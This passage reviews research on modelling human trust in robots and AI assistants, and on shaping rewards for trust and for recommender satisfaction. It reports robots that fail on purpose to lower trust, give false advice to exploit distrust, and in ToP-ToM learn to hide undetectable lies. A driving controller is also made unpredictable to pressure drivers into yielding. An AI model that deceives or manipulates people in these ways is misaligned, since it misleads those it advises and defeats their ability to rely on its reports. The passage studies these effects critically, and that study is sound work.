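The Beta model ignores the person's behaviour. If someone suddenly takes the controls, its estimate of their trust stays the same until the robot finishes a task or the person gives a rating. Xu's model, OPTIMo, uses such behaviour as evidence of trust. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probability rules for quantities that change over time.

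OPTIMo divides a session into short windows, for example of three seconds, and assigns a probability to each of 300 levels of trust. In each window it first adjusts these probabilities for the robot's performance p, using the rule

expected trust = previous trust + b + c × p + d × (p − previous p)

where b, c and d differ from person to person. It then applies Bayes' rule to what the person did. If they took control, the model lowers the probability of levels of trust at which they would have been unlikely to do so. It uses button presses and occasional ratings in the same way. A separate input records whether the person was changing the drone's target, so that the model does not count every takeover as a sign of distrust.

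For one participant, the fitted rule raised trust by 0.006 in each window of good performance. It lowered trust by 0.012 when the drone first failed and by 0.009 in each further window of failure. In five later sessions, the model correctly predicted whether this person would intervene in 72 per cent of windows. Its error in predicting their trust ratings was 0.09, but there were only five ratings to check.

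These steps do not shrink with experience, so trust does not stabilise in OPTIMo as it does in the Beta model. Guo and Yang suggest this is one reason OPTIMo had an error of 0.139 in their test, almost twice that of their own model. But they ran OPTIMo without the behavioural evidence it was designed to use, so the result is weak evidence about the full version. Chen and colleagues also used a linear rule for their table-clearing robot, in which trust rises after successes and falls after failures.

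Other researchers reduce trust to two hidden states, high and low, and estimate it from people's choices alone. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 16 people who each made 60 simulated medicine deliveries in a hospital. For each delivery, people could let a robot work on its own, which succeeded 75 per cent of the time, or steer it themselves. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a long one that described a remedy, an apology with a promise, or a denial that it had made a mistake.

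The fitting algorithm looks for the probabilities that best explain the sequence of choices. It estimated that people with high trust sent the robot on all deliveries to a single room and on 91 per cent of deliveries to several rooms. With low trust, the figures were 51 and 46 per cent. It also estimated how each event changed trust:

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
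| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |

The differences between messages are uncertain. Even if everyone had sent the robot every time, there would have been only about 240 failures, divided among four messages and two levels of trust. The model also does not show whether trust was justified. Sending the robot earned 50 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, for an average of 12.5, while manual delivery always earned 30. People who relied on the robot gave up points on average, although they may have valued the effort saved. Denial preserved high trust best, but the researchers advise against using it when the robot is at fault.

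The model estimates its hidden state from people's choices, so calling that state "trust" requires separate evidence. Mangalindan and colleagues compared the estimates with people's own ratings of their trust from 1 to 10. The estimated probability of high trust rose with the ratings along an S-shaped curve, reaching 50% at a rating of about 5. The curve describes medians over groups of ratings, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimate is for one person at one moment.

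A hidden-state model can also account for task difficulty. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied 33 people who supervised a robot arm collecting objects from shelves. Success on a hard task turned low trust into high trust with an estimated probability of 0.64, while success on an easy task did not restore it. The Beta model gives both successes the same weight unless a designer scores them differently. The 0.64 estimate has a standard error of 0.27, perhaps because low trust was rare. No participant gave a trust rating of 0, 1 or 2 out of 10.

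### From trust to behaviour

A robot that estimates trust still needs to predict what the person will do. Guo and colleagues compared two models in their 2021 simulation of the site search. In both, the probability that the person follows the robot's advice rises with trust. The models differ in what happens when the person does not follow it:

- *Disuse.* The person ignores the robot and decides alone. In the simulation, they put on protective gear with a probability equal to the danger level reported before the mission.
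- *Reverse psychology.* The person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

Bhat and colleagues proposed a third model, *bounded-rationality disuse*. The person again decides alone, but weighs the costs and usually picks the better action. If t is trust and a is the recommended action,

P(person chooses a) = t + (1 − t) × q(a)

where q(a) is the probability that the person would choose a without advice. It is proportional to exp(κ × expected reward of a). At κ = 0 the person picks at random, and as κ grows they become more likely to pick the action with the higher expected reward.

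Suppose that trust is 0.4, the person follows advice with that probability, and the reported danger is 60 per cent. Suppose also that someone weighing the costs would choose gear 95 per cent of the time. The three models then give the following chances that the person wears gear:

| Model | Robot recommends gear | Robot recommends no gear |
|---|---|---|
| Disuse | 76% | 36% |
| Reverse psychology | 40% | 60% |
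| Bounded-rationality disuse | 97% | 57% |

Advice against wearing gear makes the person more likely to wear it only under reverse psychology, which is why the simulated robot sometimes reversed its advice.

Disuse has the most support. In Mangalindan and colleagues' delivery experiment, people with low trust still sent the robot about half the time, as expected if they decided case by case. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) provides a closer test. Lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, both with advice from a simulated AI assistant. Participants answered each question alone, saw the AI's answer, made a final choice and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

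When the AI disagreed with participants' first answers, they switched to its answer more often the more they trusted it. The correlation was between 0.80 and 0.95, but it was calculated from averages for each level of trust, and single choices are harder to predict. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of correct AI diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40 per cent at other times. When the AI agreed with their first answer, participants almost always kept it. This fits disuse better than reverse psychology, which predicts that distrustful people would often have changed their answer, although Srinivasan and Thomason do not report this result separately for people with low trust.

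The evidence that Guo and colleagues cite for reverse psychology comes from interactions between people, and they tested the model only in simulation. Bounded-rationality disuse is also largely an assumption. Bhat and colleagues used it to program robots that advised 12 engineering students, but did not test whether it predicted the students' choices better than another model. The students trusted a robot most and agreed with it most often when it adopted their balance between saving time and protecting health. They may have agreed more often simply because the advice suited them better.

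### Predicting trust in an AI assistant

Knowing how much a user trusts it can help an AI assistant give better advice. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the language model Llama 3.1 8B gave a supporting explanation when a user's trust was below 5, and a reason to doubt its answer when trust was above 8. In these cases, users' final answers were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent in a group that received neither. The assistant relied on users reporting their trust after every question, which they would not do in ordinary use.

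Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to predict trust from the history of the interaction. They used 45 sessions of 30 questions to fit five methods and 30 other sessions to test them. Two of the methods keep a running score that starts at 0 and moves towards 1 after a correct AI answer and towards −1 after a wrong one:

new score = r × (1 if correct, −1 if wrong) + (1 − r) × old score

Here r sets how much the latest answer counts. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well each method detected moments of high and low trust. A perfect score is 1. A method scores 0.5 if, for example, half of its detections are wrong and it misses half of the real cases.

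| Basis of the estimate | Correlation with reported trust | F1 for high trust | F1 for low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the last five questions | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's own | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Running score | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Running score weighted by the AI's stated confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Linear regression on changes in trust | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

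None of these methods is accurate enough to decide when an assistant should intervene. Srinivasan and Thomason conclude that simple features of the interaction are not enough and that a model must account for other human factors. One likely reason is that people differ, while the running scores start everyone at the same point and change in the same way after the same sequence of right and wrong answers. In Xu's data, trust ratings varied strongly between participants. The running scores also give successes and failures equal weight, and a new answer counts as much after 30 questions as after three.

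Guo and Yang's model allows for all of this, but it learned from at least ten ratings per person. An assistant that never asks about trust would have no such ratings and would have to rely on what it had learned from other users. Guo and Yang's results are not directly comparable with Srinivasan and Thomason's because the tasks and the measures of accuracy differ.

Ordinary use also lacks the immediate feedback that both experiments provided. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants learned the correct answer after every question, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice may never find out whether the advice was right. A model that lowers its estimate of trust after every AI error would be wrong whenever the user did not notice the error.

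## Trust in a robot's planning and in its reward

The table-clearing robot that Chen and colleagues built plans with a model of trust but receives no reward for trust. The model, called the trust-POMDP, estimates the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass stand on the table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person decides whether to step in. The team earns these points:

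| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the robot starts with the bottles

In the model, the person has an estimate b of the chance that the robot will succeed with an object, and b rises with trust. The person then weighs the possible outcomes:

P(person leaves the robot alone) = σ(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure)

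where σ is the sigmoid function that also appears in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that b rises from 50 to 90 per cent. The chance that the person leaves the robot alone goes from 62 to 71 per cent for a bottle, from 27 to 80 per cent for the can, and from 5 to 86 per cent for the glass. Trust hardly matters for the bottles and matters a great deal for the glass. A robot that moves the bottles first therefore loses little if its partner distrusts it, and each success raises trust before it reaches for the glass.

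Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 online volunteers. It explained their choices only slightly better than a model that ignored trust, partly because people varied so much. More importantly, they tested whether a robot that planned with the model would do better at the task than a "myopic" robot, which ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. Both robots always succeeded when people let them act.

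In the online experiment, 101 people watched videos of the trust-aware robot and 100 watched videos of the myopic one. People intervened 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass with the trust-aware robot. The laboratory experiment used a real arm and ten people per group. Nobody stopped the trust-aware robot from taking the can, and people intervened 71 per cent less often for the glass. The trust-aware robot's teams scored significantly more points in both experiments. The average difference was 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 in the laboratory, though the second figure comes from only 20 people.

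Trust rose by about the same amount with both robots. People intervened more at the start with the myopic robot, but when they let it take the glass, the early success raised their trust sharply. The trust-aware robot's advantage therefore came from the timing of people's trust rather than its final level. Chen and colleagues later refitted the model to the laboratory data so that early successes counted for more. The new plan moved the can second instead of fourth, but they did not test it with people.

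### Failing on purpose

A robot that always succeeds can only benefit from more trust. Chen and colleagues also simulated one that drops the glass 90 per cent of the time. If the person lets this robot handle the glass, the team's expected score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, while an intervention loses no points. The best plan now starts with the glass, when trust is lowest and the person is most likely to step in.

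The researchers then let the robot fail deliberately and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The robot now reaches for the can first to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person steps in, trust is already low and the robot can go on to the glass. If the person leaves it alone, the robot drops the bottles on purpose so that the person will want to stop it when it reaches for the glass. Dropping a bottle forfeits 0.3 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person about 4 percentage points less likely to leave the robot alone with the glass. With the original reward, the reduction would have to be about 13 percentage points. The behaviour therefore depends on the reward values the researchers chose.

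They compared this plan with one that maximised trust instead of points. The trust-maximising robot reached for the glass first, since a person who intervened early would prevent a failure that would lower their trust. But it had no reason to lower trust that was too high, so someone who trusted it from the start might let it take the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs it averaged −1.67 points, compared with −1.33 for the robot that maximised points. The difference is statistically clear but small, at a tenth of a standard deviation.

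Chen and colleagues describe deliberate failure as a way to calibrate trust. It does calibrate trust in how the robot handles the glass, which it does badly. But their model uses one number for trust in the whole robot, a limitation they acknowledge, and the robot lowers that number by giving false evidence about its skill with bottles. A warning would be more direct, but their arm could not speak, and they argue that people ignore warnings once a machine has performed well for long enough, as some Tesla drivers have done. Volunteers supplied the data on how failures lower trust, but nobody worked with a robot that failed on purpose, so it is unknown how people would react, especially if they found out that the failures were deliberate.

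### Advice that contradicts the robot's own estimate

Low trust can also be useful to a capable robot. In 2021, Guo and colleagues simulated the site search with a person who tends to do the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends. The robot received only the task reward.

Suppose the robot estimates a 6 per cent chance of a threat. With the costs given earlier, and one unit of health worth five of time, the expected cost is 12 points if the person goes in without gear and 51 if they wear it, so going without is the better choice by the robot's estimate. If trust is 0.3, honest advice leads the person to go without gear only 30 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 39. If the robot recommends gear, they go without it 70 per cent of the time, and the average cost falls by 15 points to 24, even though the robot has recommended the option it estimates to be worse.

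The false advice also affects later sites, because there is a 94 per cent chance that the person finds no threat, concludes that the robot was mistaken and trusts it less. Reversed advice then works even better next time. Guo and colleagues found that low trust was about as valuable to this robot as high trust, and that trust near one half was the least valuable. Because they assumed that a failure moves trust more than a success does, low trust was also quicker to reach. When trust was slightly above one half, the best policy was therefore to lower it by giving false advice.

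The robot did not give false advice when it assumed disuse, because it gains nothing by misadvising a person who decides alone, and the advice may mislead them if they happen to follow it. High trust was then more valuable than low trust, since the robot estimated danger better than the person did. Low trust became more valuable when the researchers had the robot treat the report the person relied on as the more accurate source.

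### A bonus for gaining trust

To correct the robot's behaviour, Guo and colleagues added a bonus whenever its advice matched what the person found. At site k the bonus was

λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

which is 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.5 at the tenth. The idea is to have the robot earn trust early and then use it for the task. In the example above, honest advice has a 94 per cent chance of earning the bonus and false advice a 6 per cent chance. At the first site, honesty is worth an extra 27 points on average, more than the 15 that the robot would save by reversing its advice. At the fifth it is worth only 5. If trust has not risen to about one half by then, the robot has reason to reverse its advice again.

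This seems to have happened when trust started low. The researchers ran 10,000 simulated missions for each combination of what the robot assumed about the person and how the person really behaved. These are the averages for a robot with accurate sensors and an initial trust of 0.33, with final trust in brackets:

| Robot assumes | Person's behaviour | Task reward only | With trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
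| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 (0.22) | −833 (0.35) |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809 (0.22) | −763 (0.35) |
| Disuse | Disuse | −711 (0.48) | −713 (0.48) |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −878 (0.48) | −877 (0.48) |

In the first row, the bonus reduced task reward by 65 points and left trust only slightly above where it began. Even five straight successes would barely have raised trust to one half, and by the sixth site the bonus had shrunk to 4 points. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus reduced task reward by 3 points and raised final trust from 0.60 to 0.63.

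The second row matters more in practice, because the evidence from people favours disuse over reverse psychology. In that row, the robot reverses its advice for someone who would only have ignored it, and the bonus improves the task result by limiting the damage. Assuming disuse from the start, without a bonus, improves the result further.

Robots whose reward includes a term for gaining trust have also worked with people. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) divided their participants into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers". The disbelievers expected less of the robot and were less extroverted and less agreeable than the others. A robot may find it hard to earn a bonus for gaining trust with disbelievers, so the same bonus could affect its behaviour quite differently depending on its partner.

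### Shaping with a limit on the loss

Guo and colleagues chose the size of the 2021 bonus by hand, with no guarantee of how much task reward it might cost. It also paid for gains in trust without charging for losses, so a robot that lost trust and won it back would keep the payment. In 2023, Guo and colleagues replaced it with a term of the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before a round and s′ the state after it. Φ (phi), called the *potential*, is a number that the designer assigns to each state, in this case a higher number for states with more trust. The robot gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls.

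Over a whole task, most of these payments cancel. With three rounds, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + γ²[γΦ(s₄) − Φ(s₃)] = γ³Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₁)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so after N rounds only γᴺΦ(s_N+1) − Φ(s₁) remains. The robot can't change the starting state s₁, so its policy affects only γᴺΦ(s_N+1), a single reward for the state of trust at the end.

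In a task that never ends, the final reward vanishes because γᴺ shrinks to zero as N grows, provided that the potential stays within bounds. This is why Ng, Harada and Russell could prove in 1999 that a term of this form leaves the best policy of an infinite task unchanged. In a finite task, the final reward remains and can change what the robot does, as Guo and colleagues intended.

It also lets them limit the cost. Let V(π) be the expected task reward of a policy π, and E_π[Φ] the potential that it can be expected to end with. Call the best policy for the task alone π\*, and the best policy with the extra term π′. Since π′ is best when the final payment counts,

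V(π′) + γᴺE_π′[Φ] ≥ V(π\*) + γᴺE_π\*[Φ]

Rearranging gives the loss of task reward:

V(π\*) − V(π′) ≤ γᴺ(E_π′[Φ] − E_π\*[Φ])

The robot gives up task reward only to reach a final state with a higher potential, so its loss of task reward is at most the discounted increase in potential. If the difference in brackets is at most γ⁻ᴺε, the loss is at most ε, which the designer chooses. The designer doesn't know either policy in advance, but can meet this condition by keeping the highest and lowest potentials among all possible final states within γ⁻ᴺε of each other.

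### Choosing the potential

In the Beta model, where α and β are running totals of good and bad experiences, the simplest potential is aα + bβ. Each success adds a × wˢ to it and each failure adds b × wᶠ. Guo and colleagues want success to pay as much more than failure as the limit allows, which gives a linear program:

maximise a wˢ − b wᶠ, subject to N × |a wˢ − b wᶠ| ≤ γ⁻ᴺε

The left side of the constraint is the difference in potential between a mission with N successes and one with none. Many pairs of a and b solve the problem equally well, so the researchers set b to 0 and obtain

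a = γ⁻ᴺε / (N wˢ)

For a mission of 10 sites with γ = 0.9, ε = 30 and wˢ = 1, γ⁻ᴺ is 2.87 and a is 2.87 × 30 / 10, or about 8.6. Ten successes raise the final potential by 86 points, which discounting reduces to 30, the permitted loss. Discounted to the start of the mission, each success is therefore worth 3 points, whenever it occurs. This is much less than the 15 points that the robot saved with one piece of false advice in the earlier example, so a limit of 30 would leave some of the deception in place.

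Guo and colleagues found this pattern in the simulation, which again assumed reverse psychology. They computed the robot's best first recommendation at a site where it estimated the danger at 6 per cent. With ε = 0, the robot gave false advice whenever starting trust was below about one half. It was honest over a wider range with ε = 30 and in most cases with ε = 300. The loss of task reward stayed within ε each time.

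The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the robot's model of the person, because V(π) is the task reward that this model predicts. If real people respond to advice differently, the actual loss can exceed ε. The researchers tested the method only on simulated people who behaved exactly as the model predicted.

With ε = 300, the total value of a mission, including the extra term, was higher when the person started with low trust. Guo and colleagues suggest that low trust leaves more room to earn the trust reward. The sum above explains this more exactly, because it subtracts the starting potential Φ(s₁). In the ten-site example, each extra unit of α at the start lowers the total by 8.6 × (1 − 0.35), or 5.6 points. A robot whose partner starts with α = 20 instead of 10 gets 56 fewer points from the extra term for the same number of successes.

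This doesn't affect the robot's advice, because the robot can't change where it started. But it would matter if a designer used the total to decide which robot should work with whom, because robots would appear to do best with the people who had the fewest good experiences with them.

### Aiming for a target level of trust

A potential that always rises with α rewards increases in trust even when trust is already too high. Guo and colleagues therefore describe a variant with a target trust level, t\*. The designer chooses the potential so that the extra term is negative when trust moves farther from t\* and zero or positive otherwise.

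They did not simulate this version, which could reward the robot for giving wrong advice. If the target is 0.7 and trust is 0.8, correct advice would raise trust further and reduce the robot's reward, while wrong advice would lower trust and increase the reward. In the Beta model, only failure lowers trust, so the robot could reach the target only by making mistakes, like the robot that dropped bottles on purpose. To avoid this, the robot would need another way to lower trust, such as stating how often it is wrong, and the trust model would need to include the effect of such statements.

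### Deception that nobody discovers

In the site search, the person always finds out whether the advice was right. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) studied the card game Cheat, where the person receiving advice does not always find out. A player lays cards face down and says what they are, and the other side can challenge the claim. The robot knows whether the opponent is cheating and advises its teammate whether to challenge. All the players were simulated, and the teammate tended to go against the advice when trust was low.

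The robot can exploit its teammate's distrust in two ways. If the opponent is cheating, the robot advises against a challenge. The teammate challenges anyway and the team benefits, but the cards are turned over and show that the advice was false. If the opponent is honest, the robot advises a challenge. The teammate declines, the cards stay face down and nobody learns that the advice was false.

Yu and colleagues recorded 8,000 games with random advice and trained three policies on them. The first received a reward only for cards, at 0.1 points for each card that its team lost or the opponent gained. The second also received the estimated level of trust, from 0 to 1, at every step. The third, called ToP-ToM, received the trust payment only while trust was below one half. ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe.) In the table, accuracy is how often the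 teammate made the right call:

| Policy | Accuracy, low trust | Accuracy, high trust | False advice exposed | False advice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random advice | 53% | 62% | – | – |
| Cards only | 73% | 74% | 3,484 | 454 |
| Cards and trust | 54% | 70% | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| ToP-ToM | 42% | 72% | 192 | 1,468 |

The last two columns show how often the robot successfully used reverse psychology on a distrustful teammate. ToP-ToM almost eliminated false advice that the teammate would discover, but gave more than three times as much hidden false advice as the policy trained on cards alone. In the simulation, trust changes only when someone turns the cards over, so a reward for trust discourages only the lies that would be detected. Yu and colleagues count hidden false advice as a good outcome because it helps the team and leaves trust intact. A designer who wants honest advice would have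 to reward honesty itself, which would be easy in this game because the robot knows the truth and a program could check its advice against it.

Another problem with ToP-ToM's reward is that the robot does best by keeping trust just below one half. The reward gives 0.49 points per step when trust is 0.49 and none when trust is 0.51, while a card adds only 0.1. The reported accuracies are consistent with this. ToP-ToM's overall accuracy of 63 per cent implies that it made about 30 per cent of its decisions at low trust. The same calculation gives about 13 per cent for the policy with a constant trust reward.

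### Adopting the person's values

All of these robots had the same goal as their partners. In the site search, a person may weigh health against time differently from the robot, and then even accurate advice can reduce the person's trust in it. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, count a recommendation as a success only if its outcome was at least as good as the alternative's according to the person's own weights.

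Their robot learns these weights from the person's choices, a method called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a probability for each possible weight on health and, after each choice, multiplies it by the probability that someone with that weight would have made the choice. Suppose the robot recommends no gear and trust is 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance that the person decides alone. When deciding alone, a cautious person would choose gear 90 per cent of the time and a hurried person 20 per cent. The probability of rejecting the advice and taking the gear is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the cautious person and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the hurried one. If the robot started with equal probabilities for the two, seeing the person take the gear raises its probability that the person is cautious from 50 to 82 per cent. The robot learns less when the person accepts the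 advice, because people also accept advice simply out of trust.

Twenty-four students each completed three missions of 40 sites, with a different version of the robot each time. One version assumed the student shared its values. Another learned the student's values but used them only to predict trust and behaviour. The third used the student's values as its own reward.

| | Assumes shared values | Learns values, keeps its own | Adopts the student's values |
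|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38 | 40 | 31 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the robot adopted the student's values, trust rose by about half and the work felt easier, but the differences in performance were not statistically significant. Students could see the estimated danger and the search times, which Bhat and colleagues think was usually enough for them to decide well alone. The adaptive robot mostly learned to recommend what they would have done anyway, so high trust in it is understandable but is not evidence that it gives better advice.

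Learning each person's values may not be necessary when the robot starts with a good guess. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) extended the study to two experiments with 54 people in all. In one, the robot's initial estimate of people's values came from the choices of earlier participants, and adapting to each person brought no clear benefit to trust or performance. Adapting raised trust only in the other experiment, where the robot started with no information about what people valued.

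In simulations, the effect of mismatched values also depended on the level of danger. When 30 per cent of sites held a threat, simulated people could trust a robot with different values almost as much as one that shared theirs. At 70 per cent, a mismatch reduced trust much more. Even with shared values, trust was generally low if both the person and the robot were extremely cautious. The robot planned for what might happen, but the person judged it by the outcome, so its advice looked overcautious each time the gear proved unnecessary.

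In their earlier paper on the 12 engineering students, Bhat and colleagues argued that a robot whose values match the person's needs no bonus for trust. Such a robot gains nothing by misleading people, provided that those who distrust it decide for themselves. The argument doesn't address whether the person's values are good for the team. In 2024 the researchers suggested that a compromise might work better than full alignment, especially with someone extremely averse to risk.

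### When the task requires the other person to give way

A self-driving car may need to merge into a lane when a driver already there doesn't want to make room. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, define influence as changing a person's behaviour in a way that improves the robot's own performance. They found that this influence fades with repetition. A driver who brakes the first few times a car cuts in may later speed up to block it. One way for the car to keep its influence is to behave unpredictably, but people tend to distrust a car they can't predict.

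Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, built a controller that trades one against the other. It estimates φ, the driver's belief about the car, from 0 (it will assert itself) to 1 (it will give way). H(φ) measures how uncertain the driver is. It is highest, at 1, when φ is one half, and falls to 0 when the driver is sure either way. The controller then minimises

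β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

where β, unrelated to the β of the trust model, runs from 0 for trust alone to 1 for influence alone. The influence cost is low when the driver is uncertain, and the trust cost is low when the driver is sure what the car will do. Smaller terms favour an assertive car in the first case and an accommodating one in the second. With the researchers' settings, a driver at φ = 0.5 gives an influence cost of 0.05 and a trust cost of 0.93. At φ = 0.9, when the driver is fairly sure that the car will yield, the costs are 0.39 and 0.20.

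The controller treats the task itself, merging without a collision, as a constraint. It considers 100 possible manoeuvres at a time and gives a penalty of a billion to any whose estimated task cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, exceeds a threshold. It therefore trades influence against trust only among manoeuvres it estimates to be safe and useful for the merge.

Mun and colleagues compared trust-only, influence-only and adaptive versions of the car. The adaptive version switched to influence if fewer than 60 per cent of its last five merges had succeeded or if the driver seemed to expect the car to yield. Otherwise it used the trust setting. In simulation, drivers yielded least to the trust-only car and most to the influence-only car. An assertive but predictable car did no better than the trust-only one, so the researchers concluded that drivers yield because a car is unpredictable. But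 they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when sure, so this result follows largely from their assumptions.

Their experiment with people is stronger evidence. Thirty participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car, and encountered each version in 20 merges. They yielded to the adaptive car about as much as to the influence-only car, and significantly more than to the trust-only car. Their median trust rating on a seven-point scale was 5 for the trust-only car, 3 for the adaptive car and 2 for the influence-only car. The adaptive car thus kept more trust than the influence-only car while getting about the same cooperation, but people still trusted it much less than the trust-only car, which let them pass, and found it harder to anticipate.

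BAIT contains no fitted model of trust. The trust term in its objective measures predictability, and the researchers used participants' ratings only to check the results. The ratings suggest that predictability and trust are related, but the trust-only car was also the most accommodating, and people may have trusted it for that reason. To separate the effects of predictability and accommodation, people would need to rate a car that is predictable and assertive, which the researchers tried only in simulation. They also ran the adaptive version on a real vehicle, which merged repeatedly in front of a human driver. This showed that the controller works in real time outside a simulator, but provided no new evidence about trust.

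## Survey answers as a reward for recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which videos, articles or products to show someone next. Platforms mostly train these systems on *engagement*, which is what people do with an item, such as clicking on it or watching it to the end. Platforms can record engagement for every item they show without any extra effort from users, so they need a reason to interrupt users with survey questions.

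In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than two million interactions that users of a commercial platform had rated from 1 to 5. People who gave higher ratings had typically consumed a larger share of the item. But the share varied widely among people who gave the same rating, and satisfaction varied widely among people who consumed the same share. For example, someone can watch a video to the end and only then decide that it was misleading.

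Platforms also have a commercial reason to survey users. According to a field guide from Pinterest, UC Berkeley and the Integrity Institute, quoted by Social Media Today, ranking by predicted engagement makes users more likely to come back, and asking them about individual items can make them even more likely to.

### Predicting the missing answers

Christakopoulou and colleagues, most of them at Google, treat recommendation as a partially observable Markov decision process. The state is the user's interests and situation, and the action is the item to recommend. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presented an earlier version of the work.

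The policy is a neural network that turns a user's history into a list of numbers and gives every item a probability. It learns from logs of past recommendations with REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that raises the probability of each recommended item in proportion to the reward that followed. Older policies made those recommendations, so the researchers reweight the examples. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to recommend an item, that example counts double.

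The platform surveys users at random, asking each to rate one item they recently consumed. Only about 2 per cent respond, and thousands of interactions yield roughly one rating. A bonus that applied only to rated items would hardly affect training, so the researchers added a second network that estimates, for every item, the probability that the user would give it a 4 or 5, which they count as satisfied.

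The policy and the satisfaction network share the layers that produce most of their description of users and items. The policy learns this description from plentiful engagement data. The researchers stop the satisfaction network's gradient, the correction computed from its errors, before it reaches the shared layers, so a few noisy ratings cannot disturb the policy. They also train the policy on engagement alone until the satisfaction network is accurate enough to use.

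Most ratings are high, so a model could learn to predict that everyone is satisfied with everything. To prevent this, the researchers gave each dissatisfied answer three to five times the weight of a satisfied one. The extra weight distorts the predicted probabilities. If 80 per cent of raters like an item and each dissatisfied answer counts three times, the model learns a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 3 × 0.2), or 57 per cent. The researchers then calibrated the predictions to match the real proportions of answers.

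They also tested which information the satisfaction network needed. The time a user spent on an item predicted the rating less well than the item's identity did. The user's history and situation, with no information about the item, predicted ratings as well as all the item features together, and combining the two worked best. The network may therefore be learning partly which users tend to give high ratings. That helps predict ratings across the platform, but it doesn't help choose between two videos for the same person.

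### The reward and its threshold

The reward for an item is

reward = engagement × predicted satisfaction

With this plain product, the policy reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. The researchers got better results with a threshold. If predicted satisfaction is above 0.75, the reward is the same product, and otherwise it is zero. Suppose that engagement is the number of minutes watched:

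| Minutes watched | Predicted satisfaction | Plain product | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Under the plain product, the first video gets twice the reward of the third, because extra minutes make up for lower satisfaction. Even a video with a predicted satisfaction of 0.2 could get the highest reward if people watched it for long enough. The threshold prevents this, and the third video gets a higher reward than the first.

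However, the reward jumps at the threshold. The first two videos differ by 0.02 in predicted satisfaction, well within the error of such a model, but by 7.6 points in reward. Above the threshold, more time can still make up for lower satisfaction, so the second video gets twice the reward of the third. The threshold may also favour some users over others. If one person rates generously and another harshly, more of the first person's items will pass 0.75, and the policy will learn mainly from those items. Designers must choose between multiplying rewards, adding them and setting limits whenever they combine a learned reward with another objective.

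### What the live test measured

The researchers tested the threshold version for over a month on randomly assigned users. The comparison group had the same kind of recommender, but rewarded only for engagement. In both groups, the policy was one of several programs that nominated candidates, and a separate ranking model chose what users saw, so small effects are to be expected.

| Measure | Change |
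|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The first two rows are the main result, and both changes are statistically significant. Both rows use a metric that combines engagement with another model's prediction of the survey answer for each item, because real answers were too rare for the researchers to rely on. This model had a different design from the one in the reward and used largely different information, but two models that predict the same survey can share errors, for instance if both overrate items that only enthusiasts bother to rate. The researchers also used this metric to choose the threshold rule over the plain product. They suspect that predicting "satisfied or not" worked better than predicting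 the exact rating partly because they had trained the metric's model in a similar way.

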